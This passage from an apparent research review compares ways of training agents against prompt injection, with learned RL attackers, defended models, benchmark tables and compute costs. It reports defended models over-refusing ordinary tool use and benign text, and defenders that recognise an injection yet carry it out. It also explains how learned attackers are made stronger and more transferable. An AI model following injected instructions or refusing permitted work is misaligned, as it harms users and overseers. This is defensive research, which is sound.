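The fall in the average may be misleading. The five test families include the two templates that RL-Hammer had converged on, so the defender had probably seen similar attacks in training. The pilot also compares the trained defender with an undefended model rather than with one fine-tuned in the same way on templates alone. It therefore shows that a learned attacker can produce a narrow range of attacks, but not how much those attacks added to the defender's training.

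### RETA's reward for unfamiliar strategies

RETA, which He and colleagues published in June 2026, adds a reward for variety to the attacker's training. The attacker first learns to imitate six kinds of template. It then trains by RL against a frozen, undefended copy of the target model, and the software scores the novelty of each injection with a dictionary of known strategies:

1. A small language model reads a successful attack and writes a short name and explanation for its strategy. One strategy might be to pretend that the current task has finished, and another to disguise the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's to-do list.
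2. An embedding model converts each explanation into a list of numbers.
3. An algorithm finds 32 basic patterns, called primitives, that can be combined to reproduce all the lists approximately.
4. For each primitive, a language model reads the five explanations that contribute most to it and writes a description.
5. When the attacker writes a new injection, the software describes its strategy in the same way and selects up to five primitives that best reproduce the description.
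6. A larger model compares the injection with the descriptions of those primitives. It gives a score $s$ from 1, for a strategy they barely explain, to 5, for one they explain fully.
7. After every 50 training steps, the software adds successful attacks with a score of 1 or 2 to its records and builds a new dictionary.

The third step solves

$$\min_{V, A} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert X - VA \rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert A \rVert_1.$$

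Each column of $X$ is one embedded explanation, each column of $V$ is a primitive, and $A$ contains the weights that combine the primitives. The first term penalises errors in reproducing the explanations. The second penalises using many primitives for one explanation, so that rewordings of a single strategy share primitives instead of each getting a new one.

The score becomes a measure of familiarity, and the attacker's diversity reward is what remains:

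$$f = \frac{s-1}{4}, \qquad r_{\text{div}} = 1 - f.$$

An injection with a score of 2 has a familiarity of 0.25 and earns a diversity reward of 0.75, while one with a score of 5 earns none. Once a successful new strategy is added to the dictionary, repeating it earns a smaller reward.

RETA embeds explanations of strategies instead of the injections themselves, so a change of topic should matter less. It therefore depends on language models to describe and judge the strategies correctly.

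The attacker gets the diversity reward even when its attack fails, although success has a higher weight. RETA's training algorithm, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before combining them, so the attacker can still learn from differences in novelty when every attack in a group fails. This could help it abandon a strategy that isn't working, but it could also encourage unusual text that never works.

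### Does the diversity reward produce better training data?

He et al. tested the reward by dividing an attacker's training into five phases and training a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase. They then evaluated each defender against ChatInject, a fake-conversation attack. To measure familiarity consistently, they used a separate dictionary built from the fixed templates and the RL-Hammer attacks in their earlier experiments.

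| Diversity reward | Familiarity, first phase | Familiarity, last phase | ChatInject ASR, first phase | ChatInject ASR, last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.797 | 0.860 | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Yes | 0.777 | 0.659 | 50.0% | 20.0% |

The attacker moved away from known strategies with the diversity reward and towards them without it. This is better evidence of new strategies than ARLAS's distances, because the comparison is with a fixed set of earlier attacks. But the familiarity of 0.659 in the last phase corresponds to an average score of about 3.6 out of 5, so the old dictionary still explained much of what the attacker wrote.

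The benefit to the defender is less clear. ASR fell from 50.0% to 20.0%, but the run without the reward already had an ASR of 20.0% in its first phase, and the two runs finished only five points apart. ChatInject is also a single attack, so the experiment provides little evidence about protection against others.

### RETA's finished defender

In the full method, every injection that succeeded during the attacker's 250 training steps goes into the defender's corpus, whether or not its strategy was new. The defender first learns from safe rewrites of runs in which both the user's task and the attack succeeded. It then trains by RL on the stored injections, with separate rewards for avoiding the attacker's goal, completing the user's task and reasoning well. To score the reasoning, a judge checks at each step whether the defender has identified any text meant to redirect it and whether its next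 tool calls follow from the user's task alone.

The training tasks came from AgentDyn, and most of the tests used AgentDojo.

| Test | Model | Undefended ASR | Meta-SecAlign ASR | RETA ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six adaptive attacks | Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 12.5% | 2.92% |
| Six adaptive attacks | Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2% | 5.00% | 3.75% |
| Five held-out template families | Qwen3-4B | 33.3% | 3.52% | 2.90% |
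| Five held-out template families | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 2.67% | 1.76% |
| Agent Security Bench, fixed attacks | Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 16.2% | 9.10% |
| InjecAgent, fixed attacks | Qwen3-4B | 55.4% | 4.20% | 0.10% |

RETA has the lowest ASR in every row, including on two benchmarks with different tasks and tools. No single adaptive attack succeeded against it in more than 7.5% of cases. But the adaptive figures come from only 40 vulnerable cases per model, with six attacks on each. In those 240 runs, RETA's Qwen defender failed 7 times and Meta-SecAlign's failed 30 times. On Llama, RETA's defender failed 9 times and Meta-SecAlign's 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. RETA's Qwen defender completed 55.8% of the user's tasks under adaptive attack, close to the undefended model's 57.5%.

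An ablation on Qwen3-4B suggests that the learned attacks account for most of the gain over fixed templates. The evolutionary search succeeded in 20 of the 40 cases against the model trained with RL on fixed templates alone, in seven against the model trained on the learned attacks, and in three against the full method, which adds reasoning and separate rewards. On held-out templates, the model trained on the learned attacks has a reported ASR of 4.19%, but the paper gives the same figure elsewhere for a variant with a different description, so one of the two may be an error.

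RETA's attacker never faces the defender that later trains on its attacks. The good results therefore suggest that variety in the attacks may matter more than continuous adaptation. But the ablation doesn't isolate variety, because it includes no defender trained on learned attacks collected without the diversity reward, and none trained against a live attacker. The learned attacks were also stronger than the templates, so their strength could explain much of the gain.

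New attacks may not correct some of RETA's remaining failures. In several runs that He and colleagues inspected, the defender wrote that an injected request was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway. The outcome reward covers the whole run, so it doesn't check each tool call against the reasoning before it. He and colleagues propose adding such a check.

### Learned attackers that miss what others find

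Results can vary widely between attackers that all learn by RL. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared three such attackers against Meta-SecAlign-8B. Each started as Qwen3-4B and trained on the same 100 examples. The test covered 13 datasets of question answering, summarising and other text tasks.

| Attacker | ASR, single attempt | ASR, any of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Combined templates | 7% | – |
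| Best search by a language model | 21% | – |
| Plain GRPO | 5% | 13% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% | 70% |
| PISmith | 87% | 100% |

An attacker trained with plain GRPO did no better on average than the fixed templates, and it missed failures that they found. On a dataset of news summaries, the templates succeeded in 37% of cases and the GRPO attacker in only 3% of single attempts.

When nearly every attack fails, an attacker trained with plain GRPO converges on the few attacks that happened to work. PISmith counters this by keeping the attacker exploring and giving more weight to rare successes.

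Training the attacker on more varied tasks also made it more effective. With training examples from three datasets instead of one, PISmith's average ASR on a single attempt rose from 87% to 99%. Against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, adding tasks from another benchmark raised that rate from 24% to 52%. An attacker trained on a narrow set of tasks can therefore make a defender look safer than it is, just as a narrow set of stored attacks can.

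In the RETA study, He and colleagues used six adaptive attacks, including RL-Hammer and PISmith, but the six averaged only a 5.0% attack success rate (ASR) against Meta-SecAlign (Llama-3.1-8B) on AgentDojo. In *PISmith*, the attacker succeeded in 99% of single attempts against Meta-SecAlign-8B on InjecAgent. These results aren't directly comparable, because InjecAgent tests one decision and AgentDojo requires the attack to work within a complete task. Even so, the low ASR suggests that the adaptive attacks in the RETA study were not a severe test.

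### When no attack earns a reward

If a model is robust enough, a learning attacker may have no successful attacks to learn from. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used PISmith and RL-Hammer to train small attackers against GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each attacker then wrote ten injections for each of 560 AgentDyn cases, and none succeeded against either model.

They then trained an attacker from the same starting model on a series of increasingly robust models, ending with Terra.

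| Attacker's training | Luna, single attempt | Luna, any of ten | Terra, single attempt | Terra, any of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith or RL-Hammer, without the series | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| On increasingly robust models | 69.6% | 93.8% | 18.3% | 45.0% |

The second row shows that the targets already had weaknesses that the attackers in the first row had no way to reach, so the first row's 5,600 failed injections per attacker and target are not strong evidence of security. Practising on an easier model was not always enough. With one poorly chosen series, the attacker still succeeded in only 1.4% of Luna cases in ten attempts.

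The attacker trained on tasks from one of AgentDyn's three suites, but it also succeeded on the other two. It succeeded against Terra in 10.4% of single attempts on AgentDojo, which it had not trained on. An earlier version, trained only as far as Luna, succeeded against Luna in 41.7%.

The results of these outside tests of GPT-5.6 differ from OpenAI's own. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red's live indirect attacks succeeded in about 3% of attempts on both Luna and Terra, with Luna slightly harder to attack. In *Climbing the Hill*, Luna was much easier to attack than Terra. The scenarios and settings differed, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a developer using only one of these attackers could reach the wrong conclusion about which model is safer.

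OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on injections from GPT-Red. If that training included Luna and Terra, it left failures that a much smaller outside attacker could find. This would show that resistance to a powerful training attacker need not extend to an unrelated one, but without a matched control, it wouldn't mean that the training failed.

The attacker whose training ended on Terra succeeded against six other models without further training. With ten attempts per case, its attack success rate ranged from 21.8% on Gemini 3.6 Flash to 95.4% on a DeepSeek model. A standard template failed completely on five of the six. It succeeded in 3.6% of cases against the sixth, which used SecOPD, a defence designed to resist adaptive attacks. The learned attacker succeeded against that model in 49.0% of single attempts.

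Models from different developers therefore share weaknesses that a common fixed test misses. The success rates don't show whether the attacker used many strategies or relied on one. If it relied on one, developers could add examples of it to a fixed dataset, and much of the gap might close without an online attacker.

The attacker also succeeded against a later model version that it had never trained on. After more training against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, it succeeded in 82.3% of cases when given ten attempts. It then succeeded in 73.9% of cases against Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to prompt injection.

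### What people can add

People also find failures that remain after online training. In OpenAI's trial of IH-Challenge, paid workers still broke 11.7% of tasks after the model had trained against a live attacker. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red's result on the competition scenarios doesn't mean it is generally a better attacker than people, who may think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red has not covered.

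A learned attacker can search only the space of attacks that its developers define. GPT-Red is allowed to change one tool result or a small set of ordinary files, and it has had less training on images and on attacks spread over several turns. The RETA study covers attacks within a single session, so it excludes attacks that alter an agent's memory and take effect in a later session, however much the attacker varies its wording.

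Once a person has found such a gap, a learned attacker can help explore it. Wallace and colleagues found that a few examples or general advice on strategy were enough to steer GPT-Red. So developers could use a person's discovery to generate many variations for training, provided they also let the attacker write in the place where the new attack occurs.

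## Effects on helpfulness

Training on stronger or more varied attacks could make a defender model treat ordinary text as a possible attack and abandon tasks it used to complete. The same can happen with any attacks if training rewards stopping more than continuing. Experiments can separate these causes by changing the attacks under a fixed reward, or by changing the reward with the same attacker.

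### When stopping pays

CoER gives the defender a reward of −0.2 for stopping. If every attempt would end in either safe completion or a hijack, the defender earns a higher average reward by stopping when fewer than 40% of attempts would end safely.

Real attempts can also fail harmlessly, which earns the same −0.2 as stopping. If $s$ is the chance of finishing safely and $a$ the chance that the attack succeeds, carrying on is better when

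$$s - a - 0.2\,(1 - s - a) > -0.2, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad s > \tfrac{2}{3}\,a.$$

In Zhang and colleagues' tests against an adaptive attacker, the base model finished safely in 39.6% of runs and the attack succeeded in 41.3%, so continuing was better on average than stopping. On tasks that needed eight or more tool calls, the model finished safely in 22.3% of runs and the attack succeeded in 55.6%. At those rates, a defender that continued would score about −0.38 on average, so it would do better to stop.

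The test attacker came from late in co-training, so the defender faced better odds at the start of training than it did in the test. The defender also didn't learn to abandon long tasks. After co-training with opponent history, it completed 52.7% of them under attack, compared with 47.5% for the base model. The clean tasks in CoER's training probably helped, because stopping on a clean task forfeits a reward of +1 without avoiding any risk.

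In ARLAS, the defender never gains by stopping, because stopping earns a reward of −1, the same as a leak. A defender that is unlikely to finish a task therefore has no incentive to fail safely. The table compares three ways of handling the same task, using invented figures.

| Behaviour | Finishes safely | Attack succeeds | Stops | ARLAS reward | CoER reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always carries on | 30% | 70% | 0% | −0.4 | −0.4 |
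| Stops when suspicious | 25% | 0% | 75% | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Always stops | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1 | −0.2 |

ARLAS gives a higher reward to the defender that always carries on than to the cautious one, even though the defender that carries on leaks private data in 70% of runs. CoER gives the cautious defender the higher reward.

The results of Wang and colleagues are consistent with this weakness. Against their strongest attacker, the ARLAS agent leaked data in 34% of runs, compared with 39% for the agent trained by evolutionary red-teaming. But the two agents completed almost the same share of tasks, 35% and 34%. A leak ends the run, so none of the completed runs included one. The ARLAS agent's lower leak rate therefore mostly reflects more runs that failed without a leak. The two agents also scored almost the same on the reward they both trained on, at −0.30 and −0.32.

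### Completed tasks and safely completed tasks

A plain completion rate also counts runs in which the defender carried out the attack. The table breaks down the adaptive test results for Zhang and colleagues' six versions of Qwen3.5-9B. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Defender | Completed | Completed safely | Completed, attack also succeeded | Not completed, attack failed |
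|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 61.08% | 39.60% | 21.48% | 19.09% |
| GRPO on templates | 56.25% | 36.90% | 19.35% | 23.28% |
| PPO on templates | 63.21% | 46.70% | 16.51% | 22.27% |
| Co-training, no history | 68.49% | 52.93% | 15.56% | 18.93% |
| Co-training with history | 69.08% | 54.84% | 14.24% | 19.38% |
| CoER | 76.47% | 76.24% | 0.23% | 23.54% |

Completion rate alone understates the benefit of training, because the attack also succeeded in about a third of the tasks that the base model completed. PPO on templates raised the completion rate by 2.1 points, but it raised safe completion, where the model completes the task and the attack fails, by 7.1 points. On the longest tasks, the demonstrations in CoER's last stage raised completion by 1.6 points and safe completion by 20.5.

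Replacing templates with a co-trained attacker and opponent history raised safe completion by 8.1 points. Of those, 5.9 came from completing more tasks, so the co-trained defender was more helpful under attack as well as harder to hijack.

The last column would include any refusals along with ordinary failures. Co-training with history barely changed this figure from the base model's. CoER's figure is about four points higher than the base model's, which could reflect some extra caution, but the base model also fails 22% of clean tasks. A defender can also resist an attack and then fail for an unrelated reason. In one run that Zhang and colleagues inspected, CoER avoided a malicious change to a code repository but then wrote an incomplete tool call, so the user's task failed.

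### Different attacks under the same reward

PPO on templates and co-training used the same defender reward, so comparing them on clean tasks shows whether the source of attacks affects ordinary helpfulness. Clean utility was 77.9% for the base model, 75.6% after PPO on templates and 79.2% after co-training with history. The two trained versions differ by 3.6 points, or about six of the 157 tasks, which could easily be due to chance with only one training run per version.

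In the experiment with fixed and learned attacks in the demonstrations, three of the four defenders completed 124 clean tasks and the fourth completed 125. Changing the attacks therefore made almost no difference to clean utility.

However, a model can do worse on some tasks even when its total score is unchanged. In a separate test with the model's reasoning turned off, the base model and CoER each completed 127 of the 157 clean tasks. CoER completed seven more than the base model on AgentDyn and seven fewer on AgentDojo, where its banking score fell from 15 of 16 tasks to 11. Co-training accounted for two of the seven tasks lost on AgentDojo, and the demonstrations accounted for the other five. On travel tasks under attack, the demonstrations lowered safe completion from 82.1% to 67.1% without improving security, as the attack success rate stayed at 2.9%.

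ARLAS also shows little effect from the source of attacks. With no attack present, the Gemma agents completed these shares of unseen web tasks:

| Agent | Clean utility |
|---|---|
| Base | 38% |
| Task-only | 59% |
| Evolutionary red-teaming | 57% |
| Co-training, no history | 55% |
| ARLAS | 56% |

All four trained agents earned reward for completing web tasks, which probably explains most of their lead over the base model. Adding attacks lowered task completion by at most four points compared with training on the tasks alone, and freezing the attacker's weights made little difference. On AgentDojo, which the agents had not trained on, Wang and colleagues report completion rates of 25.7% for evolutionary red-teaming and 25.8% for ARLAS.

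### Training tasks that penalise refusal

IH-Challenge instead compares different training tasks while keeping the same kind of attacker. In one of its anti-over-refusal tasks, the system message contains a secret PIN and forbids revealing it, and the user asks for a dummy PIN for testing. The attacker must rewrite this harmless request to look forbidden, and the defender fails if it refuses.

An attacker could cheat by turning the request into a real demand for the secret. To prevent this, its instructions call for a rewrite that a cautious model would get wrong but a model that complies with any request would answer correctly. The online attacker therefore looks for legitimate requests that the current defender wrongly refuses.

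Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on three selections of tasks. Higher scores are better in every column, including over-refusal. The safety and helpfulness scores come from difficult requests that raise safety concerns.

| Training tasks | Robustness | Over-refusal score | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| Without the anti-over-refusal tasks | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |
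| Without those or the single-rule tasks | 0.924 | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.751 |

Removing the anti-over-refusal tasks raises robustness and safety by less than two points but lowers the over-refusal score by 12 points and helpfulness by 16. A developer who looked only at robustness would choose the model trained without these tasks. Also removing the single-rule tasks recovers much of the lost helpfulness. Some of those tasks forbid revealing a password or PIN, and a model can pass them by refusing, so they may teach refusal when nothing in training counteracts it.

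The score of 0.950 matches the average of two tests. One uses the same kind of task as IH-Challenge, and training raised the score on it from 0.79 to 1.00. The other uses harmless versions of TensorTrust prompts, and the score on it fell from 0.91 to 0.90. The anti-over-refusal tasks therefore improved results on similar tasks and mostly prevented a loss on the other test. The version trained without them scored 0.831, so it was only slightly more prone to over-refusal than the untrained model, which averaged 0.85.

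General ability changed little. The model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, stayed at 0.83, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 0.93 to 0.94. Chat quality fell slightly, with the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model dropping from 0.71 to 0.66 and a score for how well users like its style dropping from 0.46 to 0.40.

These losses occurred even though Guo and colleagues mixed in some ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, to preserve the model's abilities. A possible cause is that the IH-Challenge graders check only whether a reply obeys a rule, so a clumsy reply that obeys the rule scores as high as a good one. Training on fixed attacks with the same graders might have caused the same losses.

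### Published defenders in CoER's tool tests

Zhang and colleagues also ran several published defenders on their tool tasks. Clean utility was 25.48% for *MAGIC*'s defender, 13.38% for Meta-SecAlign-8B and 7.64% for a defender from Lifelong Safety Alignment, which alternately trains an attacker and a defender on jailbreaks. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B scored 77.92%. The Lifelong defender had an attack success rate of only 2.36% under adaptive attack, but it completed so few tasks that the low rate is weak evidence of security.

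These figures don't support a ranking of the training methods, because the defenders have different base models and Zhang and colleagues did not report how the untrained versions performed on the same tasks. A score of 25% could be a large loss or no loss. *MAGIC* and Lifelong Safety Alignment also trained their defenders for conversation, so weak tool use may explain low scores better than refusal does. The totals don't distinguish a refusal from a badly formed tool call.

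The effect of Meta-SecAlign's fixed training corpus on helpfulness depends heavily on the base model. Zhang and colleagues quote published AgentDyn results in which the 70B version completed 53.4% of tasks under attack, compared with 6.2% for Llama-3.3-70B, the model it was trained from. Results from the 8B version alone would suggest that training on the corpus destroys an agent's usefulness.

### Fixed corpora and their own base models

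*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) compared how defended models and the original models responded to technical documentation that used words such as "bypass" and "override" for legitimate purposes. The original Llama-3-8B refused none of the 61 examples, but it refused 70.5% after StruQ training and 24.6% after SecAlign training.

Some failures started before the model had read any outside text. On AgentDojo, the SecAlign model refused to use its tools at the first step in 47.4% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for the base model. In one case, a user asked for a quarterly report in a documents folder, and the model replied that it couldn't access files, although it had a tool for listing them. The StruQ model rarely refused at this step but wrote an invalid action in 69.1% of tasks.

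(The paper's completion rates are harder to use. They add up to 100% with the time-out rates, so a run seems to count as complete if it ends within ten steps, even if the agent never did the task.)

Meta-SecAlign had less of both problems. At the first step it never refused, and it wrote an invalid action in 5.2% of tasks. Li and Zhao report false refusal rates of 0.2% for Meta-SecAlign and 0.6% for its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. These figures must come from a different test set, because 61 examples can't produce rates that small. Training on a fixed corpus therefore doesn't have to cause over-refusal. The earlier tests on Llama-3.3-70B showed that the position of the injections and the choice of target responses can determine whether a defended agent remains useful.

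Training on some fixed datasets does make models less helpful. One possible reason is that when a dataset always treats an extra task as an attack, a model may learn to reject extra tasks in general. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) put two harmless tasks in one prompt. Defended models often refused the second task more than half the time, and in some cases up to 90% of the time, although they handled it correctly on its own. Adding one word common in attacks raised refusal rates by 40–50%, while adding a comparable neutral word did not.

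A subtler problem arises when an agent needs to follow legitimate directions in a tool result. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to change a password without further help. The process requires a verification code, which the agent can get with its tools. The undefended model retrieves the code and finishes, but a defended model stops and asks the user for it. Training had repeatedly penalised the defended model for following directions in tool results and rarely rewarded it for following legitimate ones.

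Dhouib and colleagues measured how much SecAlign++, the training recipe behind Meta-SecAlign, reduced the helpfulness of two other base models. They also tested their own method, RAISED. Both methods train on stored attacks.

| Model | Training | AgentDojo clean utility | AgentDojo ASR | AgentDyn clean utility | AgentDyn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | None | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
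| Gemma-4-12B | SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | None | 48.5% | 11.7% | 25.0% | 17.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | SecAlign++ | 50.2% | 4.0% | 22.2% | 7.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | RAISED | 50.2% | 0.5% | 25.0% | 1.9% |

SecAlign++ lowered Gemma's clean utility by 16 points on AgentDyn, where outside content can include legitimate instructions that the agent has to follow. It caused no comparable loss on five other tests of tool use, so the model hadn't become worse with tools in general. The loss on Nemotron was small, so the effect of the same recipe can depend on the base model.

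Under attack on AgentDyn, the SecAlign++ version of Gemma completed 46.2% of tasks, compared with 55.5% for the undefended model. The difference is much smaller, if there is one, when counting only tasks completed safely, meaning without the attack succeeding. Attacks succeeded in 53.4% of the undefended model's runs, so it completed at most 46.6% of tasks safely. The SecAlign++ version completed at least 45.2% safely, so the undefended model's lead is at most 1.4 percentage points.

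RAISED keeps more of the original behaviour by changing what the defender learns to imitate. The undefended model first invents tool-using tasks, including some that can be completed only by acting on guidance in a tool result. It solves them and then writes injections for the stored runs. The defender learns to match the probabilities that the undefended model gave each possible next token when no injection was present:

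$$L(\theta) = \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\big).$$

Here $q_i$ contains the undefended model's probabilities at position $i$, and $h'_i$ is the text before that position, with or without an injection. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. The loss keeps the defender close to the undefended model on clean text and trains it to respond to injected text as if the injection were absent. Legitimate guidance appears in both the clean and the injected text, so ignoring it would raise the loss.

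To isolate the effect of the training objective, Dhouib and colleagues trained Gemma on the same 5,000 injected runs with the RAISED loss, supervised fine-tuning or DPO. They then measured how far each version's probabilities diverged from the original model's on 500 ordinary questions. The average divergence was 0.0010 with the RAISED loss. It was 44 times as large with supervised fine-tuning and 29 times as large with DPO. They also report that the RAISED loss preserved more utility on agent tasks at similar robustness, and that training on the model's own tasks improved utility further.

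With the attacks held constant, the training objective clearly affected helpfulness. The same loss could be used with injections from an online attacker, because it needs only a clean version of each run for its targets. But Dhouib and colleagues trained on stored injections and tested against attacks that did not adapt to the defender, so the low attack success rates may not hold against one that adapts.

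## What each method costs in compute

An online attacker uses compute that a developer could otherwise use for a larger corpus or longer training. If a co-trained defender resists attacks better than one trained on stored examples, the extra compute may be part of the reason. The published papers show where much of the compute goes but rarely give a total.

### What a developer pays for

A fixed corpus takes most of its resources at the start, when people or a model write the attacks and the developer prepares labels, target responses or graders. The compute needed later depends on the training method. DPO needs no defender runs during training, whereas RL needs one or more for each attacked task, and each run has to be graded.

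An online attacker adds other costs:

- It writes new attacks throughout training, often after long private reasoning.
- It may test drafts on the defender before submitting one.
- If it learns, its weights need updates too.
- If training uses opponent history, saved models have to stay loaded.
- Programs or judge models have to check that its attacks are valid.

The compute used by test queries is easy to overlook because, as in GPT-Red's training, the software discards these runs, so they don't appear in the training data. The attackers in ARLAS and CoER make no test queries. Their injections go straight into runs that count towards training, so most of their extra compute goes to writing injections and training the attackers.

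### An illustrative calculation

If a developer scores eight defender runs for every attack, a stored attack takes only those eight runs. An online attacker that first makes ten test queries raises the total to 18 runs, or 2.25 times as many, before counting the attacker's own tokens and updates.

The developer can spread the cost of the queries by training several defenders on the same attack. With $k$ scored runs per defender, $q$ test queries and $n$ defenders, the number of defender runs relative to stored attacks is

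$$\frac{kn + q}{kn} = 1 + \frac{q}{kn}.$$

The table gives this ratio for $k = 8$.

| Test queries per attack | One defender | Two defenders | Five defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 1.63 | 1.25 |
| 40 | 6.00 | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 13.50 | 7.25 | 3.50 |

Reusing attacks saves less compute if they don't transfer. If only half of them work on a second defender, each attack is useful for 1.5 defenders on average, and the ratio for ten queries rises from 1.63 to 1.83. Wallace and colleagues replayed stored GPT-Red attacks on several OpenAI models, and the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones.

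The same formula applies when one defender trains on an attack in several passes. A fixed corpus of strong attacks may have needed as many queries to build, but the developer makes those queries only once. RETA saves compute this way by collecting its attacks from a single training run against an undefended model.

An attacker that learns by GRPO can require much more compute, because GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. If the attacker makes eight attempts, each with ten test queries and one scored defender run, the defender runs 88 times, 11 times as often as with a stored attack. Eighty of those runs test drafts, and the eight scored runs can train both models.

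Finding each successful attack also takes more compute as the defender improves. In OpenAI's trial of IH-Challenge, people needed about 67 attempts for each success against the original GPT-5-Mini and about 250 against the trained version. A model attacker with a fixed query budget would likewise submit more failed attacks as training went on.

### Meta-SecAlign and CoER

Meta-SecAlign takes little compute to train. Chen and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter version in seven hours on eight H200 GPUs, or 56 GPU-hours. The 8-billion-parameter version took less than half an hour on eight H100s, or under 4 GPU-hours. The corpus has 19,157 preference pairs, for which the original model wrote about 38,000 responses. Chen and colleagues generated these once and reused them in every training run. The trained model takes no more compute to run than the original.

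CoER's co-training used 56 GPUs at once, so it consumed 56 GPU-hours every hour, for a model with only 9 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues divided them as follows:

| Job | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Updating the defender | 8 |
| Running the current defender | 16 |
| Updating the attacker | 8 |
| Running the current attacker | 8 |
| Running old attackers | 8 |
| Running old defenders | 8 |

The last four jobs, which use 32 of the 56 GPUs, are needed only because the defender trains against live attackers. Adaptation explains only part of the difference in compute between CoER and Meta-SecAlign. Meta-SecAlign trains on stored single-turn responses, whereas CoER's defender has to carry out long tasks with tools during training, as it would in RL on fixed attack templates.

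Opponent history also reduces how much the models learn from each run, because when a current model faces an old opponent, only the current model learns. CoER's defender learns from 75% of the runs with injections, compared with all of them in the version without history, so it would need a third more runs to learn from the same number of attacks.

Zhang and colleagues also found that each GRPO training step took seven to eight times as long as a PPO step on the same GPUs, presumably because GRPO runs each task several times. They caution that this doesn't compare the total compute needed to reach the same performance. However, the GRPO version they tested had trained for 50 steps, which would take as long as 350 to 400 PPO steps. The PPO version trained on the same templates resisted adaptive attacks better after only 240 steps, so GRPO's weaker result in this experiment wasn't due to a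 shorter training time.

Fine-tuning used 16 GPUs both before and after co-training. The last stage also needed demonstrations from stronger teacher models. To compare fixed and learned attacks in the demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues had both teachers attempt each of the 5,760 source tasks and kept one run per task. Each dataset therefore took 11,520 teacher runs. They don't report how much compute these runs used.

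### ARLAS and GPT-Red

Wang and colleagues report the amount of data ARLAS used but not its hardware or training time. Each RL iteration had 128 tasks with 16 runs each, or 2,048 runs. The 15 iterations in their results therefore took about 30,700 runs of up to five steps, with both the attacker and the agent writing at every step. The total could be twice as high, because the two models faced different opponents and so may have trained on separate runs.

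ARLAS reduces some of these resource requirements by training adapters instead of all the model's weights. Saved attackers can then share one base model, so fifteen of them don't need fifteen full copies.

The 10,000 demonstration runs before RL also probably saved compute. By making the attacker stronger, they raised the expected share of 16-run groups with a successful attack from about 28% to 98%. Without them, ARLAS would need about 3.5 times as many runs to get the same number of useful groups, or roughly 5,200 extra runs per iteration. At that rate, the runs saved would equal the demonstration runs after about two iterations. This overstates the saving somewhat, because the demonstrations came from larger models, which use more compute per run, and an attacker without them might still have improved slowly.

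Training GPT-Red took far more compute, about as much as the RL stage of recent production models in the GPT-5 series, according to Wallace and colleagues. They call it the largest documented safety training run but give no figure in GPU-hours. The total also includes jailbreak tasks and ordinary tasks that preserved the attacker's general abilities, so only part of it went to training against prompt injection.

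Training an attacker on this scale for a single model would roughly double the RL compute spent on that model. If three models shared the attacker, it would add about a third to the RL compute for each. The extra compute is easier for OpenAI to justify than for a smaller developer because OpenAI releases new models often and can reuse the attacker, though later models may need new attacks.

### Attacks as a share of the budget

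In one jailbreak project, making the attacks took much more compute than training the defenders, so training time alone would greatly understate the total. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that the whole project took about 5,200 GPU-hours, of which 80% (about 4,160 hours) went on crafting jailbreaks and 6% (about 310 hours) on training models. The estimate doesn't separate attacks used in training from those used in tests, so we can't tell from it how much compute the training attacks alone took.

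Using a single model as both attacker and defender can take less compute. In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues found that self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training only the defender, in line with its 50% increase in training samples, and needed no extra GPU memory. The attacker writes each attack once, without test queries, so these figures are close to the extra time needed for attack writing and attacker updates alone.

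People can also write attacks, but figures for what they cost are harder to find. Wallace and colleagues cite the cost of human red-teaming as a reason to automate it but give no figure. The IH-Challenge trial allows a rough estimate. If all 19 prize pots for each version of GPT-5-Mini held the usual $510, the prizes totaled $9,690 per version. Excluding base pay, that is about $99 for each task people broke on the original model and $313 for each one they broke on the trained model. The amount paid would be lower if some pots went unclaimed.

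### Which comparisons hold compute equal

Several experiments control part of the cost, but none of those that compare stored with live attacks on agents controls all of it.

| Comparison | Held equal | Unequal or not reported |
|---|---|---|
| CoER: templates or a co-trained attacker | Defender's RL settings | Training steps, attacker's compute |
| CoER: fixed or learned attacks in demonstrations | Number of demonstrations, teachers, fine-tuning updates | Cost of training the saved attackers |
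| Self-RedTeam with ordinary demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B | Total time, to within three minutes | Variety of attacks |
| GPT-Red: separate or successive attempts by a frozen attacker | Number of defender queries | Attacker's own tokens |
| GPT-Red: defenders trained against three attackers | Training tasks | Total compute |

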